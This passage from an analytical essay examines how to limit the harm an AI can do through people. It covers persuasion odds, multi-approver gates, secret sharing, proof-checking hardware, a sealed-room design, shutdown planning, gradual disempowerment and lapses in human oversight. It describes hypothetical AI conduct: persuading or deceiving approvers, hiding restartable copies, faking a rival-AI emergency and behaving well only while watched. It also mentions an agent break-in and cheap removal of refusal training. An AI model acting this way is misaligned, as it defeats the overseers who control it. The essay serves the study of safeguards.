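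These gifts are an example of X in the earlier formula for an AI's spending, which stands for money that arrives outside the operator's cap. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the case as evidence that an AI can acquire money simply because people find it entertaining. But Ayrey held the key to the wallet, so the bot could not spend anything without him. With the key, it could have paid for a great many $25 tasks.

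Attachment is probably the hardest of these routes to measure. Experimenters can't randomly assign people to a year of friendship with a chatbot, and the known cases were reported because they were unusual. These cases show that some people will give money, campaign or take serious risks when an AI encourages them. No case so far shows an AI choosing a person for their access and building a relationship with them until they used that access.

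### Advice that people want

Advice can do harm even when people act entirely for their own reasons. In one thought experiment, a user asks a language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can power a house. The design works, the user puts the plans online, and people all over the world build the generator. It can easily be turned into a bomb, but nobody thought to ask about that before the plans were shared, and now they can't be taken back.

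The model in this story has no bad aims and answers the question truthfully. An unaligned model could give the same answer on purpose, and the user would see no difference. Limits on the model's own actuators would not help in either case, because the user willingly does the building.

The story also shows a gap in the inventory of stores. The operators list everything the AI can reach before the generators exist, so the inventory leaves out the generators' fuel and the garages that would hold it. About three grams of this fusion fuel contain as much energy as the 30,000 litres of petrol in the road tanker described earlier. An upper limit that covers only existing stores is therefore too low for an AI that can tell people how to make new ones.

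One objection is that this is about dangerous technology becoming cheap, and has little to do with misaligned AI. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts that description and thinks it makes matters worse. He argues that superhuman AI is dangerous because of the power its knowledge confers, whether humans or machines use it. He calls a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one, but he thinks AI might find one much sooner than people would have alone.

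AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen doubts that this will last, because armed forces and others will want models without these restrictions, and because undoing the training is cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model for a few hundred dollars made it far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic agent.

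Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that society will control the equipment, screen the DNA orders and catch the people responsible. This applies Haddon's method to everyone, not just to the AI. Nielsen's own examples give it some support. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, believed that a very simple bomb was possible, and at least two people later produced plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to obtain. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and by one historian's account it made enough sarin to kill millions, but its attacks killed dozens.

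Advice is therefore least dangerous when the recipe needs something scarce and guarded. Uranium is scarce, but the ingredients of a home-made fusion generator might not be. Nielsen expects that society's habit of fixing problems as they arise will work well in the short term, then fall behind as AI speeds up discovery. He gives no figures for when that might happen, and his argument depends on recipes that may not exist.

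An operator could completely prevent an AI from giving harmful advice only by stopping it from telling anyone anything, and nobody would pay for such an AI. But limits on the dangerous materials people can have still work, whether a person or an AI came up with the plan to use them.

### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics think an AI working only through people would rarely do much harm. Their arguments are about how likely the harm is and don't lower the strict upper limit on its size, but a low enough probability may matter more to an operator than a high limit.

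The power of persuasion may be limited. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. A brilliant chess program that starts with half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, and an AI that can only send text may be similarly handicapped. One rough scale of persuasive ability runs from below human level, through the good salesman and the charismatic leader, to something like hypnosis and then complete control of another person's behaviour.

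In the experiments, current AI was better than expert debaters at changing opinions in short written conversations. It beat them by supplying more information faster, and nothing in the results resembled hypnosis. Hackenburg and others had earlier found that larger models brought diminishing gains in persuasion when the AI sent only a single message. The evidence so far suggests that AI persuasion has a limit well below mind control, but it can't show where that limit is for future models.

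The objection that an AI could cause harm through people doesn't depend on the AI being exceptionally persuasive. Finance managers pay invoices every day, and fraudsters with ordinary skills get some of them to pay false ones.

Strangers are also wary of requests. Participants in the persuasion studies were paid to talk with an AI, and according to the petition study, getting people's attention may be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Prisons hold many persuasive people, and few of them talk their way out, but it does happen. In 2015 Joyce Mitchell, who worked in the tailor shop of a prison in New York State, hid hacksaw blades in frozen meat for two murderers she had grown close to. A guard who did not know about the blades took the meat to them without putting it through the metal detector, and the men escaped.

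An AI can approach far more people than a prisoner can, but each approach is also a chance for someone to raise the alarm. Suppose it writes to people one at a time. Each agrees with probability a, reports the message with probability r, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is

a/(a + r)

Suppose an AI asks one person after another to steal a key until someone agrees or reports it. If, to use made-up figures, one person in 1,000 would agree and one in 100 would report the request, the AI succeeds 9% of the time. If it instead asks for a photograph of a gate, and one person in five would agree and one in 1,000 would report it, it succeeds 99.5% of the time. Wariness protects well against requests that look wrong but hardly at all against requests that look ordinary. The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on the first report, and at Knight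 Capital nobody acted on 97 emails.

The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. If each participant has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, it stays secret about 90% of the time with ten participants, but less than 1% of the time with 500. This is a strong reason to doubt schemes that need hundreds of knowing accomplices, such as a coup, but a much weaker one if the helpers don't know that there is a plot. If each helper's chance of giving it away is only one in 10,000, a plot with 500 helpers stays secret about 95% of the time. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, and most learned that they had been enriching uranium for a bomb only after the United States had dropped it.

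Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see a description of their task but not its purpose. An AI could divide a scheme into such tasks, though some steps are hard to disguise. A trained biologist, for example, would probably recognize a dangerous virus. A small plot may also be enough, since one engineer can release the warehouse's ammonia.

Someone who receives a strange request can also ask a different AI about it. Good evidence suggests that AI can talk people out of beliefs as well as into them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The second AI would often have false claims to rebut, because the most persuasive models in the British study also made the most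 false claims.

We don't know whether a warning from a second AI would win against a skilled persuader. In the experiments with debaters, each conversation had a single persuader and nobody arguing against it. The second AI also has to be independent of the first. If the warehouse's staff check its emails with another copy of the same model, an unwanted aim in one copy is likely to be in the other. The engineer will also ask for a second opinion only if the message seems odd to him.

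## Can the limits bind the people an AI persuades?

A person who does what an AI asks can do only as much harm as that person's own access allows. In the warehouse, the AI can put $7 million and 40 lives at risk through email alone, but only because the finance manager and the refrigeration engineer can each act without anyone else's consent. The firm can take away their power to act alone without restricting the AI's email.

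Suppose the bank refuses to send more than $50,000 a day from the main account, whoever asks, and a bookkeeper checks the statements every week. An AI that has completely won over the finance manager can then take at most $350,000 before anyone notices, so the limit falls to $5.35 million and 40 lives. Suppose the valves also need two keys turned together, and the engineer and the shift supervisor each hold one. If the AI can win over only one of them, the limit falls to $350,000 and no deaths.

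The bank's cap limits the loss to $50,000 a day even if the AI persuades everyone in the building, provided nobody there can raise the cap. The two-key valve stays shut only while at least one keyholder refuses to open it, so it makes a release less likely but doesn't lower the strict upper limit. The two keys also protect only the valves. The engineer owns tools and could cut a pipe, so the second key should also control the plant room door.

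Armed forces and banks have used gates like these for decades against employees who might be disloyal or deceived.

### Two keys and a code

Two officers staff each underground launch centre for America's Minuteman missiles. They have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another launch centre has to do the same. Many American weapons also have a coded lock, called a permissive action link, that keeps the warhead from arming until someone enters a code that the crew doesn't have in advance. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, partly out of worry that host countries' troops might seize the weapons.

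A coded lock gives no protection if everyone knows the code. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) repeats a claim by the disarmament group Global Zero that the code guarding US nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years. The US Air Force has denied the claim.

As far as the public knows, nobody has ever launched or detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. That record isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people have tried. Other checks on nuclear weapons have failed. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised. Several people were supposed to inspect the missiles, but they all skipped the inspection or did only part of it.

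The two-person rule applies to the crews but not to the president, who can order a launch alone. An AI that deceived the president would therefore not have to persuade the crews.

### Three approvers at Citibank

Banks separate duties so that no employee can complete a risky transaction alone. One person enters a payment, another approves it, and a third compares the accounts afterwards. Barings, a British bank, let Nick Leeson run both the trading and the record-keeping in its Singapore office. He hid his losses until 1995, when they reached £827 million and the bank collapsed.

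Citibank required three people to approve large transfers, a procedure it called "six-eye". In August 2020 it meant to pay $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, and instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). The bank's software sent any payment out of the bank unless someone overrode that default, according to the law firm Cadwalader. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to fill in three fields on a screen. According to the court's opinion, quoted in JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed*, all three employees wrongly believed that one field was enough. Ten asset managers refused to return about $500 million, and Citigroup won its appeal against them only in September 2022.

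In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it 90 minutes after the bank had posted it (Fortune (2025)). The sum was 15 times what the banking industry wires in a day, by Claims Journal's figure, and no money left the bank. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year, according to Lang (2025), in *Bank error in your favor*. The number of large payments that staff checked correctly isn't public, so we can't calculate an error rate from that count. The count also covers only honest mistakes, which were so large that somebody was bound to notice them.

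Cases of deception are a better guide to what an AI might do. By the FBI's count, Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion in 2024 to fraudsters who used email to pose as executives or suppliers. That same year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million in 15 transfers after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. An AI that can imitate colleagues can make one person's decision feel like a group's, so the bank's own system has to collect each approval directly from the person authorized to give it.

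### Keys in several hands

Dual control can also protect a secret, such as the code to a vault. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a number so that any two keyholders can recover it but one alone learns nothing about it. The number is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each keyholder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two keyholders can draw the line through their points and read off the number. One keyholder can't narrow it down, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. To require k keyholders instead of two, the scheme uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

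When a secret is split into shares, no amount of intelligence can recover it from too few of them, because the information isn't there. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of Vermeer and Heitzenrater's RAND report on superintelligent AI, proposes building safeguards on such limits from mathematics and physics, which would leave persuasion as one of the few ways for an AI to get past them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect persuasion to be uncertain and to risk detection, and they propose splitting secrets and requiring several people's approval to make it harder. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

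Thieves have already beaten such schemes without breaking the mathematics. In March 2022, hackers stole about $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network built for an online game. A withdrawal needed five of nine keys, but the company behind the game held four of them and had access to a fifth. The hackers reportedly got in by sending one of its engineers a fake job offer, and nobody noticed the theft for six days. The hackers who stole $1.5 billion from Bybit also got past a rule requiring several people to sign. They altered the web page where the signers reviewed the transfer, so every signer saw a routine payment.

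### How much does another approver add?

Let p be the chance that an AI persuades any one approver. If k approvers decide independently and all must agree, one attempt succeeds with probability pᵏ. For three approvers and p = 0.1, that is 0.001.

An AI can try more than once, however. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Independence matters even more than the number of attempts. Suppose that with probability c the AI finds an argument, or a forged document, that convinces every approver at once, and that otherwise they decide separately as before. An attempt then succeeds with probability

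c + (1 − c)pᵏ

The table uses p = 0.1 and c = 0.05.

| Approvers | Success per attempt if independent | Success per attempt with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

If the approvers share a weakness, adding seven more to the first three gives almost no extra protection, and the AI has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. Citibank's three employees all held the same false belief, and Bybit's signers relied on the same display. Approvers are more independent if they look at different evidence. In the warehouse, the engineer might read the AI's request while the supervisor reads the pressure gauge and calls the manager who supposedly ordered the work.

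The risk also depends on how many people could serve as approvers. If any three of seven keyholders can open a vault, and the AI tries each of them once with a 10% chance of success, it has a 2.6% chance of persuading at least three. That is 26 times the chance of persuading three specific people. If any three of 50 employees can open the vault, the chance rises to 89%. Spare keyholders protect the firm against illness and lost keys, but each one also gives the AI another person to try to persuade.

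Detection can matter more than all of this. Suppose that an approver who isn't persuaded reports the attempt one time in ten, and that the first report ends the AI's attempts. With three independent approvers, about 25% of attempts are reported. An AI that keeps trying until it succeeds or is reported has a 0.4% chance of success, compared with 63% over 1,000 attempts if nobody reports any. With the shared weakness, its chance is still 18%, because nobody reports an argument that persuades all three approvers. A firm that already has three approvers will usually gain more from making refusals easy to report than from hiring a fourth.

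### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail small groups of people, so they think it risky to let such groups control anything catastrophic. They don't want an AI to have that control either. Their alternative is hardware that acts only after it has checked a mathematical proof:

1. People write the rule that a device must obey in a formal language that a computer can check.
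2. An AI writes the program that will run the device, together with a proof that the program obeys the rule.
3. A small, simple program checks the proof line by line.
4. Secure hardware in the device runs the AI's program only if the proof passes.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and one checker they cite is only 300 lines long. The people in charge need to understand the rule and the checker, but not the AI or its proof. Even an unaligned AI could write the program, because no argument or threat will make a false proof pass. They would use such hardware in DNA synthesis machines, military drones and the chips that run AI.

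They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find that way.

The design assumes that AI can write the proofs, which was seriously in doubt in 2023 but is much less so now. It also assumes that real chips and sensors behave like their mathematical models. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip, and a rare instruction slowly charges it until it opens a back door. They propose devices that erase their own keys, or destroy the dangerous material they hold, when they sense tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker could then disable a device by setting off its sensors. The hardware would also have to be in use everywhere, because an AI could order DNA from anyone who still had an ordinary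 machine.

The most common criticism concerns the first step, writing down a rule for harm that a computer can check. This is easy for a rule like "The valve stays shut while the door counter shows anyone inside." It is harder for "This DNA will harm nobody," because a proof would need an accurate model of the human body, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that rules that are easy to state, such as letting nobody into a computer without valid credentials, would already make the world much safer. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a proof, someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and would rather work directly on what could go wrong.

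Both points apply to the warehouse. A proof about the valve's controller would be valuable because it would rule out the undiscovered software flaws that make such gates unreliable, but it would not cover an ammonia pipe that somebody left out of the drawing.

### Sealing the operator in with the AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that doesn't need a definition of harm and is meant to remove the AI's reason for using people. The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives each answer a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps give no reward.

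The AI chooses its actions to maximize only the total reward in the current episode:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m

That total is final by the time the operator can act outside the room. An AI whose only goal is that total therefore gains nothing by persuading the operator to rob a bank, even if it could.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The AI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into tampering with that memory later. To discourage such beliefs, they multiply the initial weight of each hypothesis by a factor β, less than 1, for every memory cell the hypothesis needs to predict events during an episode. With β = 0.5, a hypothesis that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight it would otherwise have. They assume that modelling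 the outside world as well as the room takes more memory than modelling the room alone, and prove that, for a small enough β, the AI will probably end up with a harmless model of its rewards.

The proof covers only what happens eventually. Cohen and colleagues offer informal reasons for optimism about the period before that. They also assume that no information leaks from the room, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the AI considers. The last assumption requires so many hypotheses that they call their algorithm "wildly intractable".

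This design works only if the AI wants reward in the current episode, whereas an upper limit on harm would hold whatever the AI wanted. If training gave it some other aim, such as spreading copies of itself, the sealed room would only delay it, because the operator will eventually leave and remember what the AI wrote.

Even an AI with the intended aim has reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this problem safe enough to fix by trial and error, for example by asking the AI in a later episode to argue against its own proposal. That seems too relaxed for some questions, because an operator could leave with plans like those for the fusion generator and publish them before anybody saw the danger. Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail, in which the AI threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward.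 They reply that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing.

### Getting control back

If these gates fail, people will need a way to stop an AI that is already acting on its own. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides such incidents into those from which recovery would be extremely costly and those from which it would be impossible. The purpose of preparing is to move as many as possible out of the impossible group. Gruetzemacher gives two examples of what that would take:

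- Robots would need a fresh cryptographic authorization from people at regular intervals, and would stop without it. Hardware or firmware would enforce this, so that other software could not override it.
- Every large energy system would keep a physical rapid shutdown in human hands that nobody could block by computer alone. Restarting would take two people with physical credentials.

If an authorization lasts 24 hours, a hijacked fleet of 100,000 household robots can run for at most a day after people stop renewing it, which is still long enough to do enormous harm. An hourly authorization would be safer, but then a one-hour fault at the issuing office would stop every robot in the country. The office also controls the whole fleet, so an AI that persuaded its staff could keep the robots running.

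Gruetzemacher treats accidents and hostile AI differently. For accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers would cut the connections, much as trading halts stop a falling market. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Against an AI that deliberately resists, officials would escalate in steps, from isolating one data centre, through closing networks, to shutting down power and industry. Each step would stay in force until they confirmed the threat was gone, because the AI might have hidden copies of itself on household devices, with a program that restarts them once the news reports that restrictions are easing.

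The last step could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends backup power and stocks of food and medicine, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect people to survive it. The paper doesn't cover how anyone would detect an incident or confirm that it was real, and it covers coordination between countries only briefly. The first gap matters most here because an AI that couldn't reach the power grid might do as much damage by convincing officials that another AI had reached it and that they needed to order a shutdown.

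One person should be able to stop a robot or freeze a payment, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. Shutting down a national grid itself causes harm, so several people should have to approve it independently, even though that will be slower.

### The cost of binding everyone

Gates that bind everyone take up the time of honest people, who make nearly all the requests. If a firm makes 400 payments a day and three people spend two minutes each on every payment, the checks take 40 hours of work a day, which is the work of five full-time employees. Checking only the ten largest payments takes one hour, but an AI could then split a large theft into small payments, so the firm also needs a cap on the total that goes out unchecked.

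Shared control can also lock out the people authorized to use it. In February 2020, the keepers of the master key that authenticates the internet's address system had to postpone a signing ceremony for several days because the lock on a safe had failed and a locksmith had to drill it open. A similar delay at the warehouse could be dangerous if the engineer needed to vent ammonia in an emergency while the supervisor was at lunch.

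A firm that sets such rules for its own staff gains little power over anyone else, but Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs a worldwide standard for which programs powerful computers may run. Whoever writes that standard could forbid a rival's or dissident's software. Tegmark and Omohundro would restrict changes to the standard with further rules, such as a fixed voting procedure, and they warn that an AI company might capture its own government. Gruetzemacher likewise considers a recovery poor if it concentrates power.

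Concentrated power also brings back the problem these gates are supposed to solve. If seven officials can change the standard by majority vote, an AI needs to persuade only four of them, and every device in the world will then enforce the new rule.

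## Will people keep the limits in place?

A limit on an actuator lasts only until the people in charge hand the actuator over, and they may do so without any AI persuading them. Suppose a supplier offers the warehouse a discount for paying $200,000 on the day of an order, but the bank will send no more than $50,000 a day from the main account. The owner gets the bank to raise the cap to $200,000. An AI that has won over the finance manager can now take $1.4 million before the bookkeeper's weekly check, instead of $350,000. If the owner later finds the manager too slow and lets the AI make the payments, the AI can take the money without persuading anyone.

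Both decisions could make business sense. Researchers disagree about how many such decisions people will make and whether people could later take the actuators back.

### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that people can stay in control of AI far more advanced than today's without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power. Capability is roughly how well a system performs tasks, and power is how much it can change in the world. A trading program that becomes ten times better at predicting prices gains capability, but little power until somebody gives it a bigger account.

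Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it. Before that, companies have to turn it into products, and users and organizations have to change how they work. This is slow, so people get many chances to decide what a system can access. Many limits on a system's power also lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

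This argument is close to the case for limiting actuators and has the same weakness, because an outside limit gives no protection once the owner removes it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a commentator's reply, instead disputes that people can control AI without a technical breakthrough. It also argues that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with past technologies.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. This is a large concession, because they had argued that harm occurs at deployment, and OpenAI was only testing those agents. They still think known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they no longer treat control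 as easy. They think control will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

They count it in their favour that the agents misbehaved conspicuously while still far from able to do serious harm, and that the public reacted fiercely. Narayanan (2026) also writes, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework could fail if there is a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself.

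In his 2025 article *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that people should simply not cede much power to AI agents. Firms have always hired people who might pursue their own goals, and they manage that risk by supervising them and limiting their access. Access is easier to limit for an AI, because a firm can run a separate copy for each task and give it only what that task needs. For large decisions, Lee expects organizations to keep writing and reviewing proposals before acting. The reviewers know things that the AI's instructions left out, however clever the AI is. He would go further for biology, where the threat might justify closer surveillance and regulation of laboratories that can make new viruses.

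A reader replied that a sandbox works only if the AI can't hack its way out, and that human approval works only if the AI can't persuade the approver. The Hugging Face break-in a year later supported the point about hacking. Lee says at the end of the article that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and his confidence depends a good deal on that.

### Giving up control through competition

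In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect people to lose control without any AI seizing it. They argue that economies and governments serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments funded by oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

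If AI does most of the work, institutions everywhere depend less on people. Competition pushes them to reduce human control, since a firm that closely checks its AI's decisions is slower than a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind one that hands more of it to AI. The effects spread to politics, because companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying against the rules that restrain them. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, even though every AI involved may have done exactly what its owner asked.

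Kulveit and colleagues list limits that might help, such as laws that require human oversight or restrict what an AI may own, but they expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. In their view, limits reduce the value that AI can produce, and the stricter the limit, the more people gain by evading it. Countries that adopt strict limits may also become poorer than those that don't.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) also describes a loop in which institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck delegate more decisions to AI, people get less practice making them, and eventually nobody has the expertise to contest what the AI decides.

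In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that this kind of story contains only feedback that makes things worse. Societies notice what is happening to them, and people organize, protest and fight. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could set off abrupt social conflict before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it leaves open who would win, and he also lists attachment to AI among the forces at work.

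Timothy Lee answers the competition argument more directly by noting that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers could already be more productive if they cut back on review, but don't because a serious mistake costs them more than the extra speed would earn. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) likewise treats full automation as one direction developers can choose, rather than an inevitable result of the technology.

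According to Sienicki and Sienicki, delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if people also permanently lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. So it matters whether people who hand control of an actuator to an AI today could still do the job themselves.

### What are people handing over?

Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). In April 2025 they gave about 250,000. On 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

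A car at 65 mph has nearly three and a half times the kinetic energy it has at 35, so the ban removed the most energetic part of the service. California could tighten the limit quickly because it regulates the cars and their failures were visible to the public. It had treated Cruise, a competitor, more harshly, suspending its permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business the following year. In this industry, the firm with the weaker safety record lost, contrary to what a simple version of the competition argument would predict.

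Waymo's record also gives people a strong reason to relax the limits. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But a good record also leads to more driverless cars on the road. As with household robots that all run the same AI, a larger fleet raises the upper limit on harm, even while the expected number of injuries falls.

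In Utah, physician oversight of a prescribing AI loosens on a schedule. The AI, from the company Nolla Health, began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit on 5 October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments at every stage.

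A clean start would prove fairly little. An AI that makes a harmful mistake with 3% of patients has about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 without one:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

After 500 clean cases, the same reasoning rules out only rates above about 0.6%. It can't rule out that the AI behaves well only while a doctor is checking. The list of treatments does more to limit the harm. At worst, most acne creams irritate the skin, though some are unsuitable in pregnancy. Isotretinoin pills can cause severe birth defects, but the AI cannot prescribe them. Pressure to lengthen the list seems likely, since Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

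Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a household model, Neo. The columnist Joanna Stern, who tried it, reported that 1X did not let it pick up anything too hot, heavy or sharp. The restriction is sensible, because a sharp tool makes a slow arm much more dangerous, but it also prevents Neo from cooking dinner. Buyers will want 1X to remove the restriction, and the company could probably do so on every Neo with a software update.

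Enemy jamming gives armies a reason to loosen human control of armed drones. Ukraine builds more than a million small drones a year, and Russian jamming often breaks the radio link to the pilot. Some manufacturers have therefore added software that steers the drone over the last stretch without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A commander who insisted on a human pilot to the end would need about five times as many drones for the same number of hits. A person usually still picks the target, but cannot call the drone off once the link is lost.

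*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will come to see refusing to replace human operators as irresponsible. It proposes arms control that protects human authority in every country, including adversaries. A government may be safer if its enemy's weapons still depend on people who can disobey orders.

### What does it cost to let an AI only advise?

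An operator who lets an AI propose actions but not carry them out has to pay somebody to check the proposals. Let k be the cost of one check, e the chance that a proposal is harmful, c the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one, and h the harm it would do. The check pays for itself if

e × c × h > k

A two-minute check by someone who earns $30 an hour costs $1. The table uses made-up values of e and c to show how large the possible harm must be for the check to be worth its cost.

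| Harmful proposals | Share the reviewer catches | Smallest harm worth a $1 check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $20,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | $200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | $2 million |

As the AI becomes more reliable and the reviewers less attentive, the operator has reason to let it make larger and larger decisions unchecked. Even a careful operator could give away control this way, because each step would be justified.

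It is a mistake to treat e as a fixed error rate, because an unaligned AI could make 100,000 harmless proposals and save the harmful one for the day when the most is at stake. For such an AI, the operator should choose which actions to check based on the maximum loss, L, and ignore the AI's record.

The delay caused by human review can be more expensive than the reviewers' wages. In Timothy Lee's example, an AI designs a factory in five minutes, and builders then need months or years to put it up. If construction takes a year, a month of review adds about 8% to the total time. But an AI that could repair a security flaw in one minute would take 11 times as long if it had to wait ten minutes for approval. Competition will therefore create the most pressure to remove limits on fast decisions, such as those in share trading, computer security and air defence. Lee's reply to the competition argument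 is much weaker for these decisions.

Limiting what an AI can control sometimes leads to more injuries. If Waymo's software could only advise a human, every ride would need a driver. At 20 minutes a ride and $20 an hour, the drivers' wages would come to about $3.3 million a week, and by Waymo's own figures more people would get hurt.

Limits that need nobody's attention are much cheaper than those that do. Utah's list of treatments adds nothing to the cost of each prescription, and a bank's payment cap costs a firm nothing if it blocks only payments the firm never needs to make. An owner under pressure to save money has little reason to remove such limits, so they will probably outlast most approval rules.

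### Do people read what they approve?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that overseeing an AI makes people worse at overseeing it. When an agent sends request after request, its users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill to judge it and a sense of what the system is doing. Even experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's stated plan as an accurate account of what it will do.

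Timothy Lee writes that when he tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it kept asking permission to run commands, and he often didn't understand what they would do or what they were for. He got annoyed and gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He concluded that confining the agent to one folder protected him better than the approvals did.

Usage data suggest that people approve fewer of an agent's actions individually as they gain experience with it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when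 needed. This can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it is too late to stop a payment or deletion that takes a second.

The evidence from medicine is better controlled. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the supplied rating was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists made every final decision themselves. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites other studies in which people with formal authority relied too heavily on an algorithm.

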